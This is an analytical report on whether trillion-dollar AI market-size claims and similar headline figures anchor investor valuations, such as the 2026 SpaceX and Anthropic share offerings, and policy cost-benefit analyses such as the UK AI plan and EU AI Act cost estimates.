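Publication bias probably inflates the second result. One correction reduced it to 0.56, with an interval that just included zero. But the correlation between offers and prices remained above zero after every correction. Nearly all of the results came from laboratory experiments, classroom exercises or imagined scenarios.

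Ambitious offers also made a deal less likely (*g* = −0.42) and left the other side less satisfied. The Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports Harvard professor Max Bazerman's objections that some studies exclude negotiations that end without a deal, and that participants may be keener to agree than real negotiators are. Both problems would make aggressive offers look more profitable than they are.

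Petrowsky and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 1,052 Americans played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could spend at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million. Higher openings led to higher counteroffers, even though three of the four opening prices were above the buyer's limit. Higher openings also made buyers angrier and more likely to expect the talks to fail. The seller followed a script and rejected any counteroffer below the opening price, so the last counteroffer is only a proxy for a negotiated sale price.

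The higher counteroffers may have had causes other than anchoring. Buyers who saw a higher opening offer thought the seller was more powerful, and may have concluded that a low bid had no chance. They also reported thinking less about the plant's advantages, the opposite of what we would expect if a high number brought its good points to mind.

The valuation a company proposes when selling shares is similar to an opening offer, since investors can refuse it or bid less. A total addressable market is not an offer, so these results apply to it less directly. The effects were also smaller when people negotiated over several issues at once, as they often do when investing in a private company.

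### Start-up pitches

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether investors pay more when a start-up claims a larger market, by sending them pitches that are identical except for that claim. None appears to have randomly varied a start-up's projected revenue or asking valuation either.

Researchers have run experiments with real investors, but to answer other questions. Zhang (2020), in *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry*, varied the gender, race and age of start-up founders in two experiments. In one, American venture capitalists rated profiles they knew were invented, in return for introductions to real start-ups that matched their preferences. In the other, Zhang sent invented pitch emails to venture capitalists around the world. *Attracting Early Stage Investors* describes an experiment on AngelList, a website that connects start-ups with investors. The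 experiment varied the information in emails about start-ups, and information about the founding team strongly influenced investors' decisions.

Researchers could test the effect of market size claims with the same methods. They could randomly give investors a company profile that claimed a market of $3 billion, $300 billion or $30 trillion, or made no claim, and ask what they would pay for a tenth of the company. They would also need to ask how much revenue the investors expected. If larger claims raised what investors would pay but not the revenue they expected, it would be hard to argue that the investors had learned from the claims.

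### Takeover bids and past share prices

A company bidding for another has to price a business whose value is uncertain. Baker and colleagues studied 7,020 such bids for American public companies from 1984 to 2007. Offers clustered at the highest prices the target's shares had reached in the previous 13, 26, 39, 52 and 104 weeks. Many offers exactly matched one of those peaks.

A 10 percent increase in the 52-week high was associated with an increase of about 3.3 percent in the premium that takeover bidders offered. If two companies' shares both trade at $100, but one peaked at $120 during the past year and the other at $130, the offer for the second would be roughly $3 higher. Bids just above the 52-week high were also 4.4 to 6.4 percentage points more likely to succeed than the offer price alone would predict.

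A company's past peak share price could be good evidence of value, since it may show what the company would be worth again under better management. To test this, Baker and colleagues looked at the 52-week high of the whole stock market, which also had a strong effect on offers. A new owner can't restore the part of a company's old share price that came from a general boom, so the prospect of better management can't fully explain why past peaks affect offers.

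Other explanations are harder to rule out. Shareholders may dislike selling below a price they remember, even if they know the company is no longer worth that much. Directors who accept less than a recent peak also risk a lawsuit, and a bidder who knows this might offer the peak without believing it is a fair price. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these motives.

For each 10 percent that the target's past peak added to the premium, the bidder's shares performed 2.45 percent worse around the announcement, which suggests that its shareholders thought it was overpaying.

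The influence of past peaks also seemed weaker and less certain once they were more than about 50 percent above the current price. Baker and colleagues mention the investment bank Bear Stearns, which could hardly have used its 52-week high to bargain when JPMorgan bought it as it collapsed in 2008. Even an extreme past price is a more relevant anchor than a market estimate, because someone once paid it for the same shares.

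### Revenue forecasts in blank-check mergers

A blank-check company, or SPAC, sells shares to the public before it has a business, then looks for a private company to merge with. Companies that hold an ordinary public offering rarely publish revenue forecasts, because investors can sue if the forecasts prove wrong. Companies that went public by merging with SPACs believed they had legal protection, and most published forecasts.

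*Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023) covers 480 of these deals from 2010 to mid-2022, including 373 with at least two years of forecast revenue. The median forecast was revenue growth of 39 percent a year. The table compares the quarter of companies that forecast the slowest growth with the quarter that forecast the fastest.

| Average | Slowest forecast growth | Fastest forecast growth |
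|---|---|---|
| Forecast revenue growth per year | 9% | 180% |
| Abnormal return around the announcement | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Return in the year after the merger, compared with similar companies | −19% | −61% |
| Share of companies that faced a class-action lawsuit | 9% | 28% |
| Company age at the announcement | 24 years | 7 years |
| Reported revenue in the year before the announcement | $720 million | $34 million |

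Small investors bought more shares, on balance, when the forecast was higher. After accounting for the companies' past revenue, Dambra and colleagues found no reliable relationship for institutional investors. Forecasts of faster growth also led to more discussion on Twitter, but not to more coverage in traditional media.

The last two rows of the table show why this isn't clean evidence of anchoring. The companies with the boldest forecasts were much younger and smaller, and investors may have reacted to those differences or to an exciting product. Dambra and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof of cause and effect. Investors who believed a forecast would also have behaved this way. The poor returns afterward make it unlikely that the boldest forecasts were reliable signs of quality.

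The difference between small and institutional investors may also be smaller than it looks. In 94 percent of the deals, outside investors had agreed to buy shares privately as part of the transaction. These investors were typically institutions that negotiated before the announcement, so public trading data would miss any influence the forecasts had on them.

The forecasts were usually too high. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that only 35 percent of companies met or beat them. Projected growth was about three times the actual growth of comparable companies, and the gap was wider for longer-range forecasts.

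*Finding an Alternative Path* (Alhusaini, Blankespoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of companies in ordinary public offerings give investors long-term targets for their profit margins. The targets name no calendar year, so, as with a total addressable market, investors have no date by which to check them. On average, they still looked optimistic five and ten years later. The researchers' summary, *Finding an Alternative Disclosure Path*, reports that share prices tended to rise more around the offering when companies gave more targets. That finding is about the number of targets, not how high they were.

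### Valuations of private companies

When a start-up raises money, journalists usually report its post-money valuation, which is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) estimated in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* that this figure was on average 48 percent too high for 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion. For 14 of them, it was more than twice the estimated value.

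The formula assumes that all shares are worth the same, but the newest investors often receive guarantees that earlier shareholders lack. In October 2014, the payments company Square sold shares for $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by its 388 million total shares gave a reported valuation of $6 billion. But Square had promised the new investors at least $18.56 per share if it went public, paid in extra shares if necessary. In a 2017 version of their paper, Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that Square as a whole was worth $2.2 billion at the time of the sale. Square went public a year after the sale at $9 a share.

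A company can report a rising valuation while its value falls. SpaceX sold shares in 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, and promised the new investors twice their money back. Its reported valuation rose by 36 percent, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its actual value fell by 67 percent.

The new investors may have known exactly what the guarantees were worth and paid for them, so this doesn't show that they overpaid. The error is applying the price of protected shares to unprotected ones, which comes from misunderstanding the contracts rather than from anchoring.

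Anchoring could affect people who buy the unprotected shares afterward. The trading site EquityZen advertised common shares in the online retailer Wish at "a 20.6% discount" to what recent investors had paid. Those investors had bought a safer type of share, so the offer looked like more of a bargain than it was. Employees make a similar mistake when they use the latest share price to value their stock options. This method valued some of Square's options at $6.34 each, compared with an estimated value of $2.85. To establish anchoring, researchers would have to show that people offer less when they haven't seen the headline valuation.

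Professionals use these valuations too. Mutual funds often value all their shares in a start-up at the newest price, even when the shares carry different rights. But in a survey that Gornall and Strebulaev cite, 91 percent of venture capitalists said start-ups valued above $1 billion were overvalued. Professionals can evidently distrust these valuations as a group and still use them in their accounts.

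### False claims about AI

US regulators and prosecutors have begun to act against companies that exaggerate their use of AI. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that the founder had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas did most of them by hand.

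These cases concern what a product did, which investigators can check. A market estimate is much harder to prove false, because no company has to earn the revenue it describes. The cases also do not establish how much less investors would have paid if they had known the truth.

A rise in a company's share price after an AI claim would not by itself demonstrate anchoring, because enthusiasm for a technology can raise prices even when no figure is given. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau showed this for the internet boom in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001). Shares of companies that changed to internet-related names gained about 74 percent more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, and the gains were similar whether or not the companies did much business online. Prices were already very high relative to sales. In October 1999, Nolan recounts, 199 internet companies with combined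 sales of $21 billion had a stock market value of $450 billion.

### What followed Uber's $6 trillion claim

Of the precedents old enough to have a long record, Uber's 2019 estimate of a $6 trillion market is the closest to the recent AI claims. Nolan reports that some analysts at the time dismissed it as aggressive marketing. Banks competing to manage Uber's initial public offering had reportedly suggested that the company could be worth up to $120 billion. It sold shares at $45 each, near the bottom of its planned range, which valued it at about $82 billion. The shares fell almost 8 percent on the first day of trading and dropped below $15 in March 2020, early in the pandemic.

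Uber later recovered. It made its first annual operating profit in 2023, and its shares traded at close to twice the offering price for much of 2025. Customers spent about $163 billion through Uber in 2024, less than 3 percent of the market it had described. Its revenue that year, after payments to most drivers and restaurants, was $44 billion.

The $6 trillion figure did not get Uber a high price at its offering, though the price might have been even lower without it. The size of the claim also turned out to be a poor reason to avoid the shares. But one company is too little evidence to generalize from, and WeWork, which made a similar claim the same year, later went bankrupt.

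### Whether professionals ignore market-size figures

Nolan reports that Brunicki expects professional investors to build models that start from Anthropic's existing markets, contracts and product plans and forecast revenue for about five years. Trading data from blank-check mergers and the trades that followed analysts' recommendations both fit the view that professionals rely on their own analysis. The property agents are a reason to doubt that view, since they also had detailed information and thought they were ignoring the asking price.

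A cash-flow model offers only partial protection, because most of a fast-growing company's value lies beyond the years that an analyst can forecast in detail. Suppose a company will earn $10 billion next year, its profit then grows by 40 percent a year until the fifth year, and growth is 4 percent a year forever after that. If the company pays out all its profit and investors discount it at 10 percent a year:

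- Present value of the first five years' profit: $78 billion
- Present value of all later profit: $413 billion
- Total: $491 billion

About 84 percent of the total comes from after the fifth year. Raising the assumed long-term growth rate from 4 to 5 percent would increase the total to about $579 billion, even if the detailed forecast stayed the same. Current contracts provide little evidence about which rate is right, so an analyst's sense of how large the market could become may influence the choice. Nobody seems to have tested whether a headline number affects that choice.

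Professionals can also include market size explicitly in their models. In 2014, Damodaran valued Uber at about $6 billion, when investors had just valued it at $17 billion. He assumed that Uber would win 10 percent of a world taxi market worth $100 billion. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Uber, replied that the market was many times larger, because cheap and convenient rides would attract people who didn't use taxis and might replace some private cars.

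Both of them considered market size, and their disagreement about it explained much of the gap between their valuations. They were arguing about evidence rather than anchoring, and others can challenge an assumption that an analyst writes down. But if an analyst assumes that a company will win a fixed percentage of its market, a market figure that is ten times too high makes the revenue estimate ten times too high.

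## What did the trillion-dollar market claims do in the AI share offerings of 2026?

SpaceX and Anthropic offered shares to the public in June and November 2026, after claims that their markets were worth $28.5 trillion and more than $30 trillion a year. Investors had real money at stake, which participants in anchoring experiments rarely do. But each company made only one offering, and a lot changed while investors were deciding what to pay.

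### SpaceX after its June listing

On May 20, SpaceX filed the prospectus that contained its market claim. It sold its shares at $135 each, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion. R&D World calculates that this valuation was 94.8 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion.

SpaceX shares began trading on June 12. They opened at $150 and rose to about $176, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026), then closed at $161.11, 19 percent above the offering price. Four days later they reached $225.64, two-thirds above the offering price, according to *SpaceX TAM*, a post on the finance blog Chai Over Charts.

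The gains didn't last. The Next Web reported that the shares fell below $105 in early August and recovered to around $135 later that month. They ended October at $134.72 and traded at $127.44 on November 27, about 6 percent below the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026).

Space Daily reports that SpaceX raised about $75 billion, while The Next Web reports $86 billion. The difference probably arises because the banks managing an offering usually have an option to sell up to 15 percent more shares, which would raise the total from $75 billion to about $86 billion.

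### Anthropic from August to December

Investors in Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion. By August, people were talking about a $2 trillion valuation for the public offering. On September 6, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion after its first day of trading, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

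Expectations then fell. When Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reported that investors expected it to seek a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. In November the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at up to about $1.4 trillion. On November 18 it priced the shares above that range, at $83, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WTXL's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

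The next day the shares opened at $111.50 but closed at just over $97. On November 24 they fell below the offering price for the first time, dropping as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). They have since recovered, rising 11 percent on December 4 to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

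Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its public offering, for $81.3 billion. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company raised another $26 billion in a private sale, so the two sales together brought in about $107 billion. Journalists called the public offering the largest in history, which is true if SpaceX raised $75 billion but not if it raised $86 billion.

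Reports of Anthropic's value also differ because they use two share counts. Faisal gives a market value of $999.5 billion at the low of $75.61, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 implies about 18 billion. That count is "fully diluted", so it includes shares people have a right to receive later, for example through stock options. The valuations below are calculated from these two counts.

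| | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering price, November 18 | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| First close, November 19 | about $97 | $1.28 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Low, November 24 | $75.61 | $1.00 trillion | $1.36 trillion |
| Close, December 4 | $91.88 | $1.21 trillion | $1.65 trillion |

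On a fully diluted basis, the drop from August to the end of the first day was about an eighth. Comparing the August figure of $2 trillion with the $1.28 trillion reported after the first day makes it look like more than a third.

### Two numbers that could have been anchors

Investors had heard a figure for the size of Anthropic's market and a rumored valuation for the company. Either could have influenced what they paid, but in different ways.

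If investors anchored on market size, they would have expected more revenue and paid more for the shares than they otherwise would. Companies with similar market claims might then have received similar valuations despite very different sales. SpaceX and Anthropic fit this pattern. SpaceX went public at $1.77 trillion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, although Anthropic's revenue was running at about four times SpaceX's 2025 total. But these are only two companies, and SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. The market claim also can't explain why Anthropic's expected valuation fell between August and October, since the claim had not changed.

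The rumored valuation is the more likely anchor because it was a figure for the company's value, which is what investors had to judge. If they anchored on $2 trillion, their bids would have stayed closer to it than their own analysis justified, and $1.5 trillion would have seemed cheap.

The first trade valued the company at $2.01 trillion on a fully diluted basis, almost exactly the August figure. The match is suggestive, but the price was back near $97 within about half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). By the other share count, the same trade valued the company at only $1.47 trillion. Two share counts and several rumored valuations allow many comparisons, so one close match isn't surprising.

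The rumored valuation may instead have reflected what investors were already willing to pay, since bankers sound them out before an offering. In that case, it would have fallen in October because demand had weakened.

Several other things were changing at the same time:

- **Revenue.** A Reuters report carried by Euronext said that investors were willing to value Anthropic on its forecast revenue for 2028 because it had grown so fast. At $190 billion to $200 billion, a $2 trillion valuation would be about ten times that year's revenue. But growth slowed in the third quarter. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, lists the reasons as gains by OpenAI, a shortage of computing capacity and some customers' switch to cheaper open models.
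- **Scarcity.** The 980 million shares were only about 7 percent of Anthropic's existing shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, as Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports. Altman has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI plans to list in 2027.
- **Small investors.** In late October, users of the trading forum Stocktwits were "extremely bullish" about Anthropic. Some of them may have wanted the shares at almost any price.
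- **The wider market.** The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 percent on the day Anthropic listed, and the main US indexes reached seven-month lows. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, also mentions upheaval at the chipmaker Nvidia and the election of lawmakers opposed to data centers. The market doesn't explain everything, though. When AI shares rallied on November 23, Anthropic's did not join in.

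Forecasters can also reach a valuation above $1 trillion without an anchor. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) based its predictions on Anthropic's revenue. Its median forecast for the first-day market value rose from $560 billion, when the run rate was $19 billion, to $643 billion a week later, when the run rate had reached $30 billion, and eventually to $1.10 trillion. All three forecasts were below the actual value of $1.28 trillion.

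Commentators have nonetheless drawn conclusions from the share prices. After SpaceX's first day of trading, Fortune (2026) concluded that investors were "true believers" in Elon Musk's promise of a colossal AI market. After the shares fell back, The Next Web cited them as the latest evidence that market estimates are worth little. The share prices don't establish either conclusion. If the claim had led people to overpay in June, the price would probably have fallen later, but it could have fallen just as far if investors had ignored the claim and simply lost interest in AI shares.

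Keith Snyder, an equity analyst quoted in another Fortune (2026) article, attributed 71 percent of SpaceX's value to its AI business. His model assumed "almost comical growth for AI" and still valued the company below its $2 trillion market price. He said of the AI figure in the prospectus, "I hope most investors did not give that number weight." Nobody seems to have asked investors how much weight they gave it.

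### Working back from the price

Reverse valuation lets an investor test a price without first deciding how large the AI market will be, by working back from the price to the revenue that would justify it. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran did this for Anthropic's rumored price of $2 trillion, using an after-tax profit margin of 30 percent and a cost of capital (the yearly return investors require) of 10 percent.

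The following steps reproduce his result of close to $1.2 trillion in yearly revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, with the added assumption that profit grows by 3 percent a year after that:

1. Investors who require 10 percent a year, and receive no dividends in the meantime, need the company to be worth $2 trillion × 1.1^10 in ten years, or $5.19 trillion.
2. A company whose profit grows by 3 percent a year forever is worth roughly its yearly profit divided by 0.07, the gap between the required return and the growth rate. The profit must therefore be $5.19 trillion × 0.07, or $363 billion.
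3. If profit is 30 percent of revenue, revenue must be $363 billion ÷ 0.30, or $1.21 trillion.

If investors wait 15 years, the company would have to be worth $8.35 trillion and earn $585 billion a year, which requires revenue of $1.95 trillion. This matches Damodaran's "close to $2 trillion". The longer wait raises the target because investors have to earn 10 percent a year for five more years.

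| Price today | After-tax margin | Years until the market matures | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 30% | 10 | $1.21 trillion |
| $2 trillion | 30% | 15 | $1.95 trillion |
| $2 trillion | 20% | 10 | $1.82 trillion |
| $1.5 trillion | 30% | 10 | $0.91 trillion |

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $80 billion at the end of October. It would have to grow by 31 percent a year to reach $1.21 trillion in ten years, or by 24 percent a year to reach $1.95 trillion in 15 years. If it sold many more shares along the way, the revenue needed would be higher, because today's shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

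None of these steps uses the size of the market. Anthropic needs the same revenue to justify a given price whether its market is worth $3 trillion or $300 trillion a year.

But the $30 trillion market claim can still influence whether someone thinks $1.2 trillion is achievable. That amount sounds modest as 4 percent of $30 trillion, but very ambitious as about 80 percent of the almost $1.5 trillion that businesses outside China spend on software each year. A better check is to ask which customers would pay that much, and for what.

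Other commentators have also worked without a figure for market size. Etzioni (2026), in *Is Anthropic worth $2 trillion?*, offers a calculator that takes revenue in 2028, the profit margin and the price investors pay for each dollar of profit. If revenue were $200 billion and the margin 30 percent, investors would have to pay about $33 for each dollar of profit to value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

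Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated the return to someone who bought Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation if revenue grew at Alphabet's best ten-year pace after next year. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year, less than the roughly 5 percent available on US government bonds. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4 to 13.9 percent. Dina (2026), in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*, reports that the research firm New Constructs was much more pessimistic. It estimated that a $2 trillion price would require Anthropic to earn twice Nvidia's profits by 2035, and that the company may be worth only $144 billion.

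A reverse valuation doesn't prevent anchoring on the price. It starts with $2 trillion, and a reader who spends an hour on the arithmetic may come to think of that as the normal price for the company. It also can't estimate what the shares are worth.

Damodaran used the opposite method after Anthropic filed its prospectus. He estimated how large the market for AI products would become and how much of it Anthropic could win, and concluded that its revenue could approach $1 trillion by 2036. His worst case for that year was $200 billion and his best was $1.5 trillion. He valued the company at $1.48 trillion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026).

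Damodaran's valuation was very close to the offering price three weeks later. It was also close to the $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion that newspapers were already reporting. He may have judged the company well or chosen inputs that led to a familiar number, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which. The finance professor Ludovic Phalippou, who distrusts all such models, argues in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026) that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast cash flows decades ahead for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago.

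### Damodaran's criticism and the case for large market claims

Damodaran accepts that a company's value depends on the size of its market. He objects that market-size estimates have become "a gaming tool in the hands of founders, venture capitalists and bankers". He valued SpaceX at about $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, well below its offering price. Oninvest reports that he found its plans for launches and satellites plausible, but thought the $26 trillion AI market would require AI to replace almost the entire workforce.

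$26.5 trillion is about half of what workers outside China and Russia earn, so if AI cost half as much as the workers it replaced, it would have to do nearly all of their work to bring in that much. SpaceX and Anthropic are also describing much the same market, and they can't both win most of it.

Supporters of these figures could answer that cheap AI will create demand for work that nobody pays for today. Bill Gurley made a similar argument about rides in the dispute over Uber's value, and events have partly supported him. By 2024, customers were spending more through Uber alone than Damodaran had assumed for the whole world taxi market, although Uber's total includes food delivery.

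Market estimates have uses besides persuading investors. The Next Web notes that they can guide a company's choice of products and help justify spending on infrastructure. By counting work rather than software, Anthropic is telling investors what business it thinks it is in, which may be useful to know even if the dollar figure is not.

Anthropic's supporters have better evidence of room to grow than the $30 trillion figure. About half of the 500 largest US companies pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter those customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it, as Fried reports. If that share rose to 1 percent, Anthropic's revenue from them would increase at least tenfold. But five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers pay by use, with no long-term commitment. Investors can check these numbers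 as Anthropic publishes new results.

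## How do large AI benefit figures affect policy cost-benefit analysis?

Governments use large figures for AI too, but officials can't learn from a later share price that they misjudged one. Their main tool for weighing a policy is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the policy's gains and losses in money, compared with leaving things as they are. Analysts describe what would happen without the policy, estimate the effects of each option, assign them a monetary value, discount them to present value, and vary the uncertain inputs to see whether the result changes.

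Analysts can use a borrowed headline number as the benefit of adopting AI, the cost of delaying it, or the cost of a rule. In each case they need the difference the policy makes, but headline numbers are usually totals. If AI would add £100 billion to the economy without a training program and £101 billion with it, the program's benefit is £1 billion.

Policy documents can show where a number came from and whether a decision depended on it, but not how it affected anyone's judgment, so a figure copied into a document is not in itself evidence of anchoring. No one seems to have published an experiment in which officials were given the same proposal with different AI figures.

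### Britain's £47 billion a year

In January 2025 the British government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, with 50 recommendations by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy*, the government cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". If fully realized, the gains could average up to £47 billion a year over a decade.

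*The IMF says the UK is primed to benefit from AI* (Dorrell) reported that the IMF had given a range for Britain of 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year, so the government used the top of the range. The £47 billion is probably the average amount added each year on top of the previous years' gains. Extra productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year for ten years makes the economy about 16 percent larger, which is roughly £460 billion on a GDP of £2.9 trillion, and a tenth of that is £46 billion. Most readers would likely assume the figure means a steady £47 billion a year, which would underestimate the tenth-year gain in the IMF's scenario by a factor of ten. At 0.9 percent, the same calculation gives about £27 billion.

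BCG's *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity* has since given a much larger headline figure based on a smaller estimated effect. It estimates that AI will add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or £400 billion to £1 trillion in total over the decade. Added up the same way, the IMF's 1.5 points would come to about £2.5 trillion.

As far as the published documents show, the £47 billion figure was presented with the decision but didn't inform it. The figure covers AI as a whole and doesn't separate what the 50 recommendations would add from what companies would do anyway. It would have been the same if Clifford had made 20 recommendations or none. The government's progress report a year later lists actions such as designating five zones for data centers and using AI on a third of hospital chest X-rays, but nobody can convert these into a share of £47 billion. In July 2026,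 the IMF's *United Kingdom* (2026) listed the conditions that Britain's gains depend on, including digital infrastructure, financing, skills and openness to trade. An analysis of the plan would have to estimate how much the plan changes each of these conditions.

### The €31 billion claim about the EU AI Act

In the dispute over the European Union's AI Act, the borrowed figure was a cost estimate. Mueller (2021) wrote in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, written for the Center for Data Innovation think tank, that the proposed law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent.

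The numbers come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote for the European Commission. They imagined a typical AI system worth €170,000 and estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the system's value, to meet the law's requirements for it. They had no count of AI systems in Europe, so they estimated one by taking commercial forecasts of world spending on AI, assuming that Europe's share was 22 percent, and dividing that share by €170,000.

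The law's estimated total cost therefore rises in proportion to the market forecast, even though its cost per system stays the same. Grand View Research's forecast implied European AI spending of €66 billion in 2025, while Allied Market Research's implied €32 billion.

Adding up the study's yearly estimates for 2021 to 2025 gives these totals:

| Assumptions | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, higher market forecast, no company already complies with anything | €31.3 billion |
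| The same, with the lower market forecast | €13.6 billion |
| All AI systems, higher forecast, allowing for what companies already do | €24.2 billion |
| Only the 10 percent of systems assumed to be high-risk, with the same allowance | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus the cost of certifying those systems | €4.4 billion |

The first row matches Mueller's figure. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by members of the original research team, calls the €30 billion figure a gross exaggeration. It objects that the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that grades students, and that most companies already do part of what the law requires. It also notes that Mueller attributed the numbers to the Commission's own impact assessment, which gave them more official standing than an outside study has.

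Mueller had said three weeks earlier, in comments quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), that the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems counts as high-risk. This is a fair point, since Renda and colleagues had assumed 10 percent and said the real share was unknown. But going by the table, if €4.4 billion corresponds to 10 percent, the total reaches €31 billion only when about 71 percent of AI systems are high-risk. Mueller had suggested that the affected sectors make up about 35 percent of the economy, which would give around €15 billion, and the law covers only particular uses within those sectors.

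Some of the think tank's other numbers reached the European Parliament. *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022) asked for a new assessment, partly on the grounds that a quality management system would cost a small company "at least €400,000", or 40 percent of its yearly profit. Mueller had written "up to €400,000". CEPS traced the figure to the study's highest estimate for setting up such a system, €330,000, plus €71,400 for yearly maintenance. Most of the cost is paid once, so comparing it with a single year's profit exaggerates the burden, though it would still be heavy for a small company.

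The EU adopted the law in 2024 despite the €31 billion estimate, but the estimate remained in use after that debate. In March 2026, while the EU was negotiating amendments, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE put the figure in the headline of an article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The article doesn't show how the figure was calculated, and it gives the association's own estimate as €3.3 billion a year. The €31 billion was an estimate for a five-year period that had ended by then, and the requirements for high-risk systems had not applied in any of those years.

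Under the amendments, those requirements start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. A law firm's summary, Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, attributes the delay to practical problems such as missing technical standards. Complaints about cost may have helped create the political mood for the delay, but nothing in these documents connects the delay to the €31 billion total. The Commission promoted the wider package with a full-adoption figure of its own. The package also included a proposal for digital identity "wallets" for businesses, and the European Commission's *Digital package* puts the savings from them at up to €150 billion a year if every company uses them.

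### Britain's copyright decision in 2026

British law generally requires developers to get permission before copying protected works to train commercial AI models. In late 2024 the government proposed to let them use such works unless the owner opted out. Microsoft then commissioned the consultancy Public First to study the economic stakes. The resulting paper, *Why text and data mining matters for Britain's businesses*, estimates that AI could add £510 billion to the economy by 2035, but that strict copyright rules could reduce this gain by up to £220 billion.

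This figure has the right form for a cost-benefit analysis because it is the difference between two policies. Public First modeled a broad copyright exception and a system in which developers need licences for everything, and found that the licensing system cut the gain to £290 billion. But the £220 billion difference can be no more reliable than the model's assumption about how much licensing would slow adoption. It also depends on the size of the total gain. Public First estimates that the licensing rules would cut the gain by 43 percent, which would be a loss of £43 billion if the total were £100 billion.

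Publishers, who had the opposite interest, commissioned a review of this study and two similar ones. The reviewers found that none of the three demonstrated a net gain from a broad copyright exception, according to the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026).

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) used Public First's survey of businesses but not its £220 billion figure. Officials instead estimated from OECD research that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy in 2030. They cited this range as a reason to worry that developers might withdraw their models from Britain if licensing were compulsory. But the range covers all AI adoption, and they had no estimate of how much a given copyright rule would reduce it. Under the existing law, only about 1 percent of British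 businesses said that legal risk from copyright was stopping or delaying their use of AI, though a stricter law could affect many more.

Ministers had the large figures available, but these did not determine the outcome. The officials put no money value on any of the four options and dropped the government's earlier preference. SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026) notes that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected that preference. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the government decided to wait because there was no consensus and the effects were uncertain.

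### The price of a three-month delay

Suppose a safety rule would delay the deployment of a new generation of AI by three months, and would reduce the chance of an accident costing $10 trillion by one percentage point. The expected gain is 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The cost is a quarter of a year's benefit from the technology, so the verdict depends on the yearly benefit that the analyst assumes:

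| Assumed yearly benefit | Cost of the delay | Gain from lower risk | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
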